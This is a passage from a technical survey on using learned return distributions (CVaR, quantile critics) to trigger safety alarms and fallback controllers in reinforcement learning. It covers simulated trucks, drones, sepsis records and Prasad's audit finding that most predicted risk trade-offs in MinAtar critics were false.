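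C_t + CVaR_α(remaining cost) > d

where C_t is the cost so far and d is the budget. Adding a known amount moves every possible outcome equally, so it moves the CVaR by the same amount.

This sum is correct only if the critic doesn't discount costs. Tetteh and Fleming's method uses γ = 0.99 in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so a violation 300 steps away adds only about 0.05 to the critic's prediction but 1 to the episode's total. An operator can keep the discount by stating the whole budget in discounted terms and multiplying the predicted remainder by γᵗ at step t, but such a budget hardly limits harm late in the episode.

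Averaging the critic's tail estimates over many states doesn't give the tail of the episode cost distribution either. Tetteh and Fleming describe a policy that incurs a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, and the worst tenth of its episodes averages 100. Suppose that halfway through an episode, before any cost has arisen, the state already reveals which type of episode it is. An accurate critic then gives a CVaR of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in ten. These estimates average 10, which makes a dangerous policy look well within budget.

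In the experiments, too, the tail was far worse than the mean. On a box-pushing task, one method had a mean cost of 20 per episode, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. One possible remedy is to include the unspent share of the budget in the agent's state, so that its predictions and actions can depend on past losses. With a budget of d, that share starts at 1 and falls by c/d whenever the agent incurs a cost c. Tetteh and Fleming tried four versions of this on a navigation task with many hazards, and none brought the tail within budget.

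### False alarms over a whole run

An alarm that is rare at each step can be common over a run. If every check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and a run has 200 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

To reduce the share of runs with a false alarm to 5%, an operator would have to set the false-alarm rate per check to about 0.026%, assuming the checks are independent. Real checks are correlated because the state changes little from one step to the next. False alarms therefore tend to cluster and affect fewer runs, but the operator can no longer calculate how many from the rate per check alone.

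An engineer can avoid the problem by setting the threshold on whole runs, using the highest risk score from each run that ended well. (If the score is a CVaR of returns, the engineer first reverses its sign so that higher means worse.) Suppose there are 99 such runs, and the threshold is the 95th smallest of their highest scores. The highest score of a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only the top five places are above the threshold, so the false-alarm rate is 5% per run, however strongly the steps depend on one another. A 5% rate requires at least 19 successful runs, because with fewer, a new run would exceed even the highest recorded score more than 5% of the time. Conformal prediction, a family of calibration methods, uses the same ranking argument.

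The threshold controls the false-alarm rate but does not show how many failures the monitor will miss. Random scores with a threshold set the same way would catch only about 5% of failures, provided that failed runs were as long as successful ones. Measuring the detection rate requires failed runs, which may be scarce. Even a good monitor may raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. If 10 of 1,000 runs fail and the monitor catches eight, a 5% false-alarm rate adds about 50 alarms from the 990 successful runs, so only about one alarm in seven is genuine.

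### A truck at a blind intersection

In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) tested a fallback trigger on a simulated truck. The 12-metre truck starts 200 metres from an intersection at up to 15 metres per second and must give way to crossing cars, some of which it can't see until it gets close. A new car appears about every two seconds, drives at 10 to 15 metres per second and either goes straight on or turns right. The cars never brake for the truck, which makes collisions more frequent and differences between agents easier to measure. The agent chooses once a second whether to stop, cruise or go. It earns 10 for crossing and loses 10 for a collision or a near miss, and a discount factor of 0.95 favours crossing early.

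The critic is an implicit quantile network. The trigger computes the variance of 32 evenly spaced quantiles of the return for the agent's chosen action. If the variance is below the threshold σₐ², the truck follows the agent. Otherwise, a backup policy stops the truck if it can still brake before the intersection. If it can't, the truck still follows the agent, because stopping in the middle of the intersection could cause more collisions. With braking limited to 3 metres per second squared, a truck at full speed needs 37.5 metres to stop, so an alarm closer to the intersection than that has no effect.

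Hoel and colleagues compared this trigger with cautious training based on CVaR. They trained five agents for each training setting and tested them all on the same 1,000 episodes:

| Method | Setting | Collisions | Mean crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Variance trigger | σₐ = 4 | 0.9% | 33.5 s |
| Variance trigger | σₐ = 3 | 0.5% | 34.7 s |
| Variance trigger | σₐ = 2 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
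| Variance trigger | σₐ = 1 | 0.0% | 61.2 s |
| Cautious training | α = 0.75 | 1.0% | 34.2 s |
| Cautious training | α = 0.5 | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
| Cautious training | α = 0.25 | 0.4% | 40.6 s |
| Cautious training | α = 0.1 | 0.2% | 45.0 s |

At a collision rate of 0.2%, crossings took about six seconds less with the trigger than with cautious training. The trigger also needed no retraining when the threshold changed. But removing the last collisions nearly doubled the original crossing time. Even with no collisions in 1,000 episodes, the true rate could still be up to about 0.3%.

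An operator can't read the threshold as a collision probability. The lowest of the 32 quantiles is at the 3.1% level, so if the estimates were exact, a 1% chance of a collision wouldn't change any of them. The strictest settings probably worked partly because the estimated quantiles were inexact, and partly because uncertainty about the waiting time also widens the spread of discounted returns. The operator therefore has to find a suitable σₐ by trial. Variance suits this task better than most because no outcome is much better than a prompt crossing. The same rule would be a poor choice for a trading agent that sometimes makes large profits, since those profits would also raise the variance.

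In a second scenario, with less traffic but a more obstructed view, agents that ignored risk drove through at full speed and collided in 10.8% of episodes. Agents trained on the worst half of outcomes collided in 0.1% and took about 50% longer. In one episode in which a risk-ignoring agent crashed, its critic had predicted a small chance of a negative return for driving on, but the agent drove on because the mean was still high. An alarm on the lower tail could have used that prediction as a warning.

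Hoel and colleagues object to a popular shortcut, training an agent to maximise the mean return and then lowering the CVaR level to make it cautious. The critic's predictions are for an agent that keeps following the policy it was trained with. In their two-step example, the first action leads to a choice between a gamble and a certain return of 1. A critic trained for the mean predicts the return from gambling, so a newly cautious agent avoids that path and ends up with 0. An agent trained to be cautious from the start takes the path and gets 1. A fallback trigger has a milder version of this problem, because the critic's forecast leaves out the chance that the backup will take over later.

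In another test, the truck faced traffic faster than any it had met in training, with cars driving at up to 25 metres per second. Starting it close to the intersection with a clear view was meant to exclude other sources of uncertainty. The trigger was disagreement among ten networks about the mean return, rather than the spread of returns. Without this trigger, collisions rose sharply as the cars got faster. A strict threshold on disagreement kept collisions close to zero, though the truck more often waited until time ran out. This is evidence for using disagreement to detect unfamiliar traffic, but it doesn't show that a return distribution can do so.

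In ordinary traffic, using both signals gave faster crossings than using the spread of returns alone, with the same collision rate. For the ten-network agent, a threshold of σₐ = 1 on the spread cut the collision rate from 0.9% to 0.0% but increased crossing time from 32 seconds to 71. A looser threshold of 1.5, combined with a threshold on disagreement between the networks, also gave a collision rate of 0.0%, and crossings took 49 seconds.

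### Switching while the fallback can still help

Refusing to act can be safe for a truck waiting at the stop line, but a drone that stops acting will fall. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues studied a simulated drone and a pole balanced on a moving cart, both of which fail if the controller does nothing. They first trained a safety policy in simulation to serve as the fallback. A second policy then learned to reach various goals, with the safety policy taking over when the risk was too high.

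Their critics evaluate the safety policy instead of the exploring one, so the score measures whether a rescue is still possible. The safety policy earns a reward of 1 at every step that it spends in a set of safe states, such as those where the pole is nearly upright and still. If it takes T steps to get there and then stays, its discounted return is x = γᵀ/(1 − γ), which gives

T = log((1 − γ)x) / log γ

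One fallback method converts each predicted quantile of the return into a number of steps. The risk score is the average of the slowest tenth of these predictions, a CVaR in units of time. When the score exceeds an upper threshold, the safety policy takes over. Control returns to the exploring policy once the score for its next action is below a lower threshold.

The arrival time alone can mislead, because it jumps from finite to infinite where recovery becomes impossible, while a neural network's output changes smoothly. The critic may predict a long but finite arrival time for a state from which the agent cannot recover. The designers therefore added the critic for h, which forces a switch when the agent gets too close to a limit.

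On the cart, setting both thresholds to 30 steps prevented every failure but left many goals unexplored, while setting both to 70 caused far too many failures. Taking over at 70 and returning control at 30 was the best compromise. But on the drone, equal thresholds were safer than different ones, so neither design is a safe default.

With the preferred settings, the worst run on the cart had 27 failures in 500,000 training steps, the worst on the drone had seven in one million, and some runs had none. The protected agent reached about 70% of its goals on the cart, compared with 98% for an unprotected one that failed far more often. Every failure on the cart happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the alarm had gone off, but too late. In a typical case, the critics disagreed strongly just before the failure, which suggests that they had seen little of that situation in training.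 Results also depended heavily on the safety policy. The cart never failed in three runs with one policy, but failed more than 25 times with another.

### Dead ends in intensive care

Doctors face a similar point of no return when a patient becomes so ill that no treatment can prevent death. In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) tried to recognise such dead ends in the records of 6,188 intensive-care patients with sepsis, 836 of whom died. Their method, DistDeD, trains two implicit quantile networks. One predicts a return of −1 for death and 0 otherwise, and the other predicts 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. DistDeD advises against a treatment when the CVaR from each network is below its set limit. It flags the patient's state as a probable dead end when the median CVaR over all 25 possible treatments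 is below the limit for both networks.

DistDeD flagged patients about ten hours earlier on average than a previous method that used only mean returns. Some of that lead is automatic, because CVaR is never higher than the mean. With the same predictions and limits, using CVaR always raises the alarm at least as early, both for survivors and for patients who die. Killian and colleagues did find a similar lead in both groups.

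A fairer comparison uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a score separates the two groups across all thresholds. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The earlier method had an AUC of 0.66 and DistDeD had 0.79. But DistDeD also added a training penalty that keeps the critic from overrating treatments rare in the records. Adding only that penalty raised the earlier method's AUC to 0.77, as did predicting distributions without the penalty. Once the penalty is in place, predicting distributions adds only about 0.02.

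There is a mathematical reason to doubt that the tail itself contributed much. A patient either dies or doesn't, so if the probability of death is p, the CVaR of the first network's true return is

CVaR_α = −min(p/α, 1)

With α = 10%, a 5% risk of death gives a CVaR of −0.5 and a mean of −0.05. Both measures rank patients in the same order up to a 10% risk, but CVaR is identical for all patients above that. An accurate tail estimate therefore adds no information to an accurate mean here, and any improvement must come from how the networks learn. A distribution is more useful when outcomes differ in severity, as with financial losses or collision speeds.

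### Safety margins

A person supervising several agents may want to know where a mistake would matter most. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent's safety margin as the number of random actions it could take before the chance of losing more reward than the operator can tolerate reaches 5%. In the video game Pong, the margin is large while the ball is far away and small when it is about to reach the paddle.

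Directly measuring how much reward an agent would lose by acting randomly requires many simulated futures, which takes too long while the agent is running. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) prepared a lookup table in advance. They simulated 1,000 episodes of a game, picked a moment in each, and measured the average loss from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 random actions. They paired these losses with a score that takes almost no time to compute, the gap between the agent's ratings of its best and worst actions. For each score, the table gives a loss that about 95% of the measured losses stay below. On 200 moments held back for testing, between 93% and 100% of losses stayed below the table's value, depending on the game, the agent and the number of random actions.

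In Beamrider, a shooting game, 47% of one agent's deaths and 22% of a second agent's came immediately after a moment whose score was in the top 5%. A supervisor who checked only those moments might prevent some of these deaths, but would have little time to act. At the stricter of two tolerances, the second agent's average margin was 0.99 four steps before death, no lower than its average of 0.97 over whole episodes, but had fallen to 0 by one step before death.

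The score uses no return distribution, and it can conflict with a tail estimate. If every action leads to a loss of 20, the lower tail is very bad, but the true margin for error is large because random actions can't make things worse. On a narrow bridge, a competent agent may have an excellent lower tail and almost no margin for error. The lookup table could still be useful for tail estimates. The engineer would pair each predicted CVaR with losses measured in simulation, so the alarm threshold could be in units an operator understands, even if the CVaR itself was wrong.

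### Guarantees that come from the fallback

Some wrappers around a trained agent have mathematical guarantees that hold even if the agent's critic is badly wrong. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, use a fallback controller that is known to reach a goal and stay there, though perhaps inefficiently. Their CALF-Wrapper lets a learned policy act when the critic's value for the current state exceeds the last accepted value by at least a fixed amount ν. Otherwise, the wrapper picks between the learned policy and the fallback at random, and the learned policy's chance of being picked shrinks over time.

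The guarantee holds because the learned policy can act only a limited number of times. Suppose the critic's output can't exceed 0, its first value is −100 and ν is 0.5. The value can then rise by the required amount at most 200 times, so such rises can allow at most 200 actions by the learned policy. The random turns also run out, because their probabilities add up to a finite number. After that, only the fallback acts, and it reaches the goal as it would have without the learned policy. This argument requires only an upper limit on the critic's output, so the guarantee holds even if the critic is inaccurate. In these experiments, the critic predicted only the mean.

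Combining a good learned policy with a fallback can work better than using either alone. In a task where the controller swings a pendulum upright, the best learned policy reached the goal in 77% of trials, with a mean return of −341. The fallback always reached it, with a return of −373. A wrapper that combined the two but relied mostly on the fallback also succeeded every time, with a return of −203.

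The guarantee is only that the agent eventually reaches the goal. When the settings gave a poorly trained policy most of the random turns, the pendulum was upright at the end of only 2% of trials, because time ran out before the fallback had enough control. The guarantee also doesn't limit the harm done on the way. In a task where an underwater vehicle had to avoid a contaminated zone, a cautious wrapper around a weak policy always reached the goal, but its mean return was −1,148, compared with −660 for the fallback alone.

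To prevent harm, a fallback must be able to keep the agent safe from any state in which it might take over, and it must take over in time. Malaniya and colleagues describe two older designs with this aim. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor hands control to a certified backup when it predicts a loss of safety. Recovery RL uses a learned critic for the prediction and switches when the estimated probability of a future violation is too high. If the critic underestimates the risk, the switch can come too late for even a perfect fallback to prevent the harm.

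## Do the predicted tails match what really happens?

An engineer can check in a simulator whether a critic is calibrated by comparing its predicted probabilities with the returns that follow. The result depends on which returns the engineer counts, because a critic can pass when returns from all states are pooled and still fail in almost every individual state. A critic can also be wrong in most states without those errors changing any decision.

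### Three standards of accuracy

*Average calibration* means that the predicted probabilities are right when averaged over all the states an agent visits. Suppose a delivery robot spends half its time in empty corridors and half in crowded ones. If returns fall below the predicted 10% quantile 1% of the time in empty corridors and 19% of the time in crowded ones, the overall rate is exactly 10%, as predicted. But in crowded corridors, where a warning matters most, bad outcomes are almost twice as common as the critic predicted.

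Predicted probabilities can match real outcomes on average. The method in *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (2022) predicts the probability that a policy will reach a return chosen by the user. In a test, the predictions were sorted into 30 bins, and the mean prediction in each bin was compared with how often the policy reached the target. The average gap was 0.013 in the strategy game StarCraft 2 and 0.004 in Tamarisk, a simulation of controlling an invasive plant. But a method that gave every run the same probability, equal to the overall success rate, would also have a gap close to zero, and it would be useless as an alarm because its prediction would never change.

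*Per-state calibration* means that the probabilities are right in each state separately. Grouping states by their predictions is not enough to check this. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) constructs an example of two regimes with the same predicted median, which is much too high in one and too low in the other. Any test that groups forecasts by predicted median puts both regimes together and measures only their average error.

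Mathematical guarantees have a similar gap. In *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish the largest error over all states and actions from the average error over those the policy visits. They explain that existing bounds on the largest error mostly cover environments with a finite number of states and actions, because training minimises an average. In a large environment, a critic can satisfy a bound on the average error and still be far off in a state the agent rarely reaches.

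*Decision accuracy* means that the estimate is accurate enough to lead to the right decision. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the 10% CVaR falls to 0 or below. Estimating 30 when the true value is 50 doesn't affect the alarm, but estimating 1 when the true value is −1 keeps the monitor from raising an alarm it should raise, even though the error is much smaller. A critic that is perfectly calibrated in every state would always get such decisions right, but one that is calibrated only on average might not.

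### Restarting a simulator from the same state

An agent in normal operation sees only one return from each visit to a state, which isn't enough to check a quantile. A simulator lets the engineer go back:

1. Save the simulator's complete state when the agent reaches the situation of interest.
2. Load a copy, force the action under test, and let the policy continue without further learning until the episode ends. Add up the discounted rewards.
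3. Repeat this many times and compare the observed returns with the predicted distribution.

With 2,000 restarts, 100 returns, give or take 20, should fall below an accurate 5% quantile. At the 0.1% level, too few returns fall below the quantile to distinguish a correct estimate from one that understates the risk by half.

The returns used to test a critic must also come from the policy whose returns it predicts. Groom and colleagues point out that earlier tests of flow critics compared every critic's predictions with returns from a separate reference policy, even though each critic had been trained alongside its own improving policy. Differences between the policies therefore looked like errors in the critics.

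Predicted tails are also harder to check when the agent can't observe everything. Atari games are deterministic, as Bellemare and colleagues note, but different situations can look the same to the agent, which makes the outcome uncertain to it. A critic may therefore be right to predict several possible returns for one screen, even though restarts from a single saved copy of the game all end the same way. To check the prediction, the engineer needs copies saved on several visits to that screen.

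Prasad describes a mistake that is harder to notice. Copying a simulator also copies its random number generator, so every restart replays the same future. The measured distribution then shrinks to a single value, and any predicted spread looks false. Prasad made this mistake in the first audit and concluded that all the predicted risk was spurious. The software gave no error message, and Prasad noticed only because a game in which objects appear at random played out identically every time. Giving each copy a new random seed fixes this.

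### How Prasad's audit works

The corrected audit, from July 2026, is the most direct test so far of decision accuracy in learned return distributions. Prasad trained 33 agents on Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Each game had five QR-DQN, three C51 and three IQN agents, all with different random seeds. The games are random because objects appear unpredictably and the simulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one.

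The audit concerns the choice between two actions. If one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile, a cautious agent and one that maximises the mean will agree on it. They can disagree only if each action is better at some quantiles. The *excess Wasserstein gap* measures this kind of trade-off:

excess gap = W₁(Z₁, Z₂) − |mean of Z₁ − mean of Z₂|

W₁ is the average gap between matching quantiles. For the earlier actions A (10, or −20 with a 5% chance) and B (always 8), the quantiles differ by 28 over the worst 5% of outcomes and by 2 over the rest, so W₁ = 0.05 × 28 + 0.95 × 2 = 3.3. The means differ by 0.5, which leaves an excess gap of 2.8. If A always returned 10, it would be better than B at every quantile, so W₁ and the difference in means would both be 2 and the excess gap would be 0.

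Prasad let each agent play, with 5% random actions, until it had visited 2,000 distinct states, then ranked these states by the excess gap the critic predicted between its two best actions. Prasad audited 49 states per agent, seven from each of seven bands of the ranking. The two highest bands make up the top 2%, which an operator looking for risky decisions would examine first. For each audited state, Prasad ran 2,000 restarts per action from up to 16 saved visits. After the forced action, the agent always chose the action with the highest mean until the game ended or 1,000 steps had passed.

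The measured gap is almost never zero, even between two samples from the same distribution, so it needs a careful test. The distance sums absolute differences, which makes sampling errors accumulate instead of cancelling. The resulting noise floor is proportional to the standard deviation of returns divided by the square root of the number of rollouts. In one Breakout state with a standard deviation of about 2.3, comparing two sets of 200 rollouts of the same action gave an average excess gap of about 0.07, and one comparison in twenty exceeded 0.22. In his second audit, Prasad had counted any gap above 0.05 as real, so he mistook noise for confirmation of two-thirds of the predicted trade-offs. Increasing the rollouts from 200 to 2,000 lowers the floor by a factor of about 3.2.

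The final audit therefore has two tests. Prasad confirms a trade-off if the measured gap is larger than chance would produce between two halves of the same action's rollouts. To refute one, Prasad resamples the rollouts with replacement many times, recalculates the measured gap each time, and checks whether the predicted gap is above the 97.5th percentile of the results. The noise floor raises that percentile, which makes the critic's prediction harder to refute. A correction for multiple testing aims to keep false findings to 10% of all findings. Many states are neither confirmed nor refuted, usually because the predicted gap is too small to disprove.

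### Most of the strongest predictions were false

In the top 2% of the rankings, Prasad refuted between 40% and 95% of the predicted trade-offs, depending on the critic and the game:

| Critic | Game | Refuted, top 2% | Refuted, other states | Correlation of predicted and measured gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | Breakout | 84% | 20% | 0.02 |
| QR-DQN | Seaquest | 84% | 15% | −0.01 |
| QR-DQN | Asterix | 66% | 5% | −0.04 |
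| C51 | Breakout | 81% | 10% | 0.02 |
| C51 | Seaquest | 95% | 16% | 0.05 |
| C51 | Asterix | 57% | 5% | −0.11 |
| IQN | Breakout | 64% | 7% | 0.08 |
| IQN | Seaquest | 79% | 7% | −0.11 |
| IQN | Asterix | 40% | 8% | −0.08 |

After the correction for multiple testing, Prasad confirmed no trade-off in any of the 1,617 states.

Smaller predicted gaps are harder to disprove, so the low refutation rates further down the rankings don't show that the critics were more accurate there. To allow for this, Prasad shuffled each QR-DQN agent's predictions among its audited states and repeated the tests. On average, 81% of the top shuffled predictions failed, compared with 79% of the real ones, so the critics were no better than chance at assigning their largest predicted trade-offs to the right states.

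Information missing from the agent's observations doesn't explain the failures either. Among the top-ranked states where little about the outcome was hidden, QR-DQN's refutation rate was 80% in Breakout and 91% in Asterix. Seaquest had only one such state.

The clearest failures were Breakout states in which the agent had already missed the ball and was certain to lose. All 2,000 futures gave the same return, but the critic predicted spread-out distributions that crossed, with excess gaps as high as 0.44. These states made up a fifth of the top-ranked QR-DQN states in Breakout. A monitor that scored states by the spread of predicted returns could therefore signal uncertainty when the outcome was already certain.

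The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because almost all of the measured gaps were too small to distinguish from noise, which left little real variation to predict. The audit provides strong evidence that critics predict trade-offs that don't exist, but it can't show how often they miss real ones, because it found none in these games.

Prasad also audited ready-made QR-DQN agents on the full versions of the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest. All 14 top-ranked predictions failed in Breakout, but only two of 14 failed in Seaquest, where the predicted gaps were too small to test well. The audit randomly repeated some of the agents' actions, which hadn't happened in training, so Prasad doesn't count the result as an independent replication.

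### Would the audit have found real risk?

An audit may confirm nothing because it is insensitive. To check this, Prasad built a game called RiskyGrid, in which the right answers are known. The agent walks along a ten-step corridor, and at each step it chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g with equal probability. The agent can see g, which varies from 0 to 2. Both choices have the same mean reward, so they differ only in risk.

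The same audit, applied to three QR-DQN agents, confirmed trade-offs in 143 of 147 states, and g was 0 in the other four. The correlation between predicted and measured gaps was 0.92. Where the true CVaRs clearly differed, the critic's CVaR identified the safer action at least 99% of the time. In a second version with gambles as small as 0.05, the audit confirmed 96–100% of the real trade-offs at every gamble size, and the correlation was 0.89.

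These controls show that the audit can detect real trade-offs and that a quantile critic can learn them. But RiskyGrid is much easier than the other games. The gamble resolves immediately and the agent can see its exact size, while in Breakout a bad move may lose the game many steps later. The control therefore doesn't show which feature of the harder games makes the critics fail. Prasad trained the networks directly on measured returns and showed that they can represent the true distributions, which suggests that the problem lies in the training process rather than in the network's size or design.

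C51 doesn't have the misleading fixed points that Rowland and colleagues found in quantile learning, yet it failed as badly. Prasad suspects the cause is that all three methods train a neural network on its own predictions while its policy changes. More training didn't help. Between 500,000 and 3 million steps, the average Breakout score of three QR-DQN agents rose from 8.6 to 14.4, while the refutation rate went from 81% to 83%. The false predictions also differed between agents trained in the same way. For a typical state that one agent ranked at the top, the others predicted a gap only 3.8% as large.

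### Does the critic pick the safer action?

An operator may care less about the exact size of a trade-off than about which action is safer. Prasad tested this in the top-ranked states where the measured 10% CVaRs of the two actions clearly differed. The table shows how often the action with the better predicted CVaR was truly safer, compared with the action with the better predicted mean:

| Critic | Game | States | Safer action, chosen by CVaR | Safer action, chosen by mean |
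|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% |
| QR-DQN | Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% |
| QR-DQN | Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% |
| C51 | Breakout | 17 | 65% | 71% |
| C51 | Seaquest | 18 | 28% | 56% |
| C51 | Asterix | 14 | 36% | 57% |

In Breakout, QR-DQN's tail estimates were useful. Choosing actions by them gave a CVaR that averaged 0.20 below the better action's, compared with 1.36 when choosing by the mean. In Seaquest they were worse than chance, and the average gap was 0.65 instead of 0.30. IQN's estimates also helped in Breakout, but were no better than chance in Seaquest and misleading in Asterix. Prasad found no signal that an operator could use to decide in advance whether to trust a given critic.

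The samples are small. QR-DQN's 34% in Seaquest is 12 of 35 states, which is only weak evidence that the estimates are worse than chance. The result was clearer for the 25% CVaR.

QR-DQN had a refutation rate of 84% in both Breakout and Seaquest, but its tail estimates helped in one game and misled in the other. A critic's CVaR can still be useful when its refutation rate is high, because CVaR depends on a distribution's position as well as its shape. Suppose one action is worse than another at every quantile, but the critic wrongly predicts that the two distributions cross at the top. The predicted trade-off is false, but the CVaR still ranks the actions correctly.

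### Three repairs that failed

The first of three remedies Prasad tried was cautious training, in which QR-DQN agents chose actions by 25% CVaR and formed their targets with the same rule. The agents played well, but between 88% and 98% of their top predictions failed and none passed. Acting on the lower tail throughout training evidently doesn't teach an agent to predict it more accurately.

Averaging the quantiles of five critics helped somewhat, because each critic makes different errors and averaging cancels some of them. The refutation rate fell from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. Eight real trade-offs appeared in Breakout and none in the other two games. The correlation with the measured gaps was still at most 0.14 in every game.

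The last remedy was *monotone recalibration*, which adjusts the size of every predicted gap without changing their order. Prasad fitted the adjustment on some states and tested it on others. It worked almost perfectly on RiskyGrid, where the critic had the right order and only the sizes were off. But rescaling can't supply information that the critic never learned, and on MinAtar the only adjustment that lowered the refutation rate did so by shrinking the largest predictions to between 12% and 22% of their original size, after which the critic no longer predicted any real trade-off.

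Prasad also trained a classifier to recognise false predictions from 13 features of the shape of the predicted distributions. Its AUC was 0.92, but the size of the predicted gap alone did equally well, so the classifier had learned only that the largest predictions were the most likely to be false.

### What this means for a monitor

The audit is evidence against monitors that rely on predicted differences in risk between actions, such as one that switches to whichever action has the better lower tail. Most alarms instead check whether the outlook from the present state is bad, whatever the agent does next. If both actions in a state have a 30% chance of disaster and otherwise identical returns, the excess gap is zero and Prasad's screening ranks the state last, even though an alarm should go off there.

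A monitor could also work even if the critic's predicted trade-off is wrong. Suppose a critic wrongly predicts an excess gap of 0.4 between two actions, but the CVaR of both falls by 10 whenever the agent is close to failure. Prasad's tests would show that the predicted trade-off was wrong, but a monitor based on the CVaR would still work. The audit's data could help to establish whether critics behave like this. Prasad released the raw returns and the trained agents, so an engineer could count how many returns fell below each predicted 5% quantile and check whether the states with the worst predicted CVaR had the worst outcomes.

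The audit also provides little evidence about very rare disasters. Its typical noise floor was 0.07, and the excess gap is twice the smaller of two areas, the one where the first action is better and the one where the second is, so an area of 0.035 could escape detection. If all of that area were in the worst 10% of outcomes, the 10% CVaRs would differ by 0.35, but if it were in the worst 1%, the 1% CVaRs would differ by 3.5. An action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing an extra 20 points adds an area of only 0.02, so the audit could easily miss it, even though avoiding such actions might be the main purpose of a safety monitor.

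MinAtar is also very different from most settings where people want alarms. Its agents collect points and can't lose any, so the worst outcome is that the score stops growing. A robot that falls or a trader who loses a large sum produces a much more distinct lower tail, which might be easier to learn, or harder if such events are rarer.

### Other comparisons of predicted and real returns

Haußmann and Kandemir tested the absolute predictions that an alarm would use. They trained critics for four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, then froze each policy and compared the predictions with its actual returns. Their results for IQN were poor:

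| Robot | Predicted spread as a multiple of real spread | Real returns inside the 80% interval | The same, after removing errors in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.0 | 5% | 97% |
| Walker2d | 4.9 | 46% | 100% |
| Hopper | 11.2 | 24% | 100% |
| Ant | 1.2 | 27% | 85% |

The 80% intervals contained far fewer than 80% of returns, even though they were too wide, because the predicted means were wrong. Haußmann and Kandemir attribute these errors to training targets taken from the more pessimistic of two critics. On HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant, the predicted means were typically too low, and the excessive spread lowered the bottom quantiles further. A monitor with a fixed limit on the return would probably raise many false alarms on these robots.

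An engineer could allow for a constant error by choosing the threshold from the scores of successful runs. That wouldn't help if the error varied from state to state, and these averages don't show whether it does. Critics can also err in different directions. Haußmann and Kandemir's own critic was closer to the real spread on the first three robots, but on Ant it predicted only 74% of the real spread. Its 80% intervals contained between 1% and 20% of real returns.

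A critic can also predict the mean accurately and still get the tail wrong. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) compared critics trained with different loss functions on a simple chain where the only reward comes at the end. With one loss, the predicted distribution could collapse while its mean stayed about as accurate as that of critics that fitted the whole distribution well. An engineer who checked only average returns would not notice that the lower tail had disappeared.

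Groom and colleagues found more favourable evidence in a small machine-replacement problem, where critics had to find the policy with the best 10% CVaR. C51 and IQN both succeeded, with a CVaR of −18.50, while a flow critic that paired its samples at random chose the policy with the best mean and had a CVaR of −20.08. However, these critics trained on fresh draws from the target distribution, whereas a deployed agent sees one outcome at a time. Like RiskyGrid, the experiment shows that critics can learn useful estimates of the tail under good conditions.

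Groom and colleagues explain that, with only one observed outcome per update, their flow critic learns the average of the quantiles that follow each possible next state. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.05 to a state where the return is always −20, and otherwise to a state where it is always 10. The critic would predict 8.5 with no spread, so an alarm on its lower tail would not go off.

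They also measured accuracy under a fixed policy on a simulated robot-manipulation task, using 1,578 state-action pairs. They compared predicted and real returns using a form of the Wasserstein distance that gives large gaps extra weight. The typical distance was 12.2 for C51, 16.7 for IQN and 54.2 for an earlier flow critic, Value Flows. Accuracy varied with the critic, but these distances combine errors at all quantiles, so an engineer can't use them to pick the critic with the best lower tail.

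Tail estimates may be more useful when averaged over many states. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026) uses them to decide which terrain a four-legged robot should practise on. A critic predicts 32 quantiles of future safety costs, such as leg collisions and excessive tilting. The method averages the two worst quantiles over all steps of an episode, and then over up to 128 recent episodes on the same kind of terrain. The robot practises more on terrain where this average is high. In a simulated test that favoured harder terrain, the failure rate was 4.8%, compared with 6.2% for the best alternative, but results varied enough between training runs that the difference could partly be chance.

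This suggests that the upper tail of predicted costs carries some information about which conditions are dangerous. An alarm needs more than that, because it must act on the estimate at one moment, when errors have little chance to cancel. It also reacts only to extreme estimates, which are the most likely to contain large errors. Suppose the true CVaRs of an agent's states are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 2, and both are normally distributed. Among states with an estimate of −5, the average true value is then only −1. Prasad describes the same effect as a "winner's curse" in the ranking of predicted trade-offs, and it applies to any monitor that flags the states with the worst estimates.

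## Can calibration methods repair the estimates?

An engineer can correct a critic whose predictions are consistently too high or too low by measuring its error on new runs. In Haußmann and Kandemir's simulated HalfCheetah, an extreme case, the critic's 80% intervals contained only 5% of real returns. A simple correction using about 200 more runs could bring that figure close to 80%. But the correction guarantees this coverage only on average, so the intervals could still be wrong in the situations where an alarm matters.

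### A lower bound from held-out runs

*Conformal prediction* turns any prediction into a bound with a known error rate. Suppose an engineer wants a lower bound on the return that fails in at most 5% of runs. The engineer freezes the critic and the policy, and then:

1. Runs the agent 199 more times, recording the critic's 5% quantile at the start of each run and the return that followed.
2. Gives each run an error score, which is the predicted quantile minus the actual return. A positive score means that the return fell below the prediction.
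3. Sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the 190th.
4. Subtracts that score from the critic's prediction at the start of every future run.

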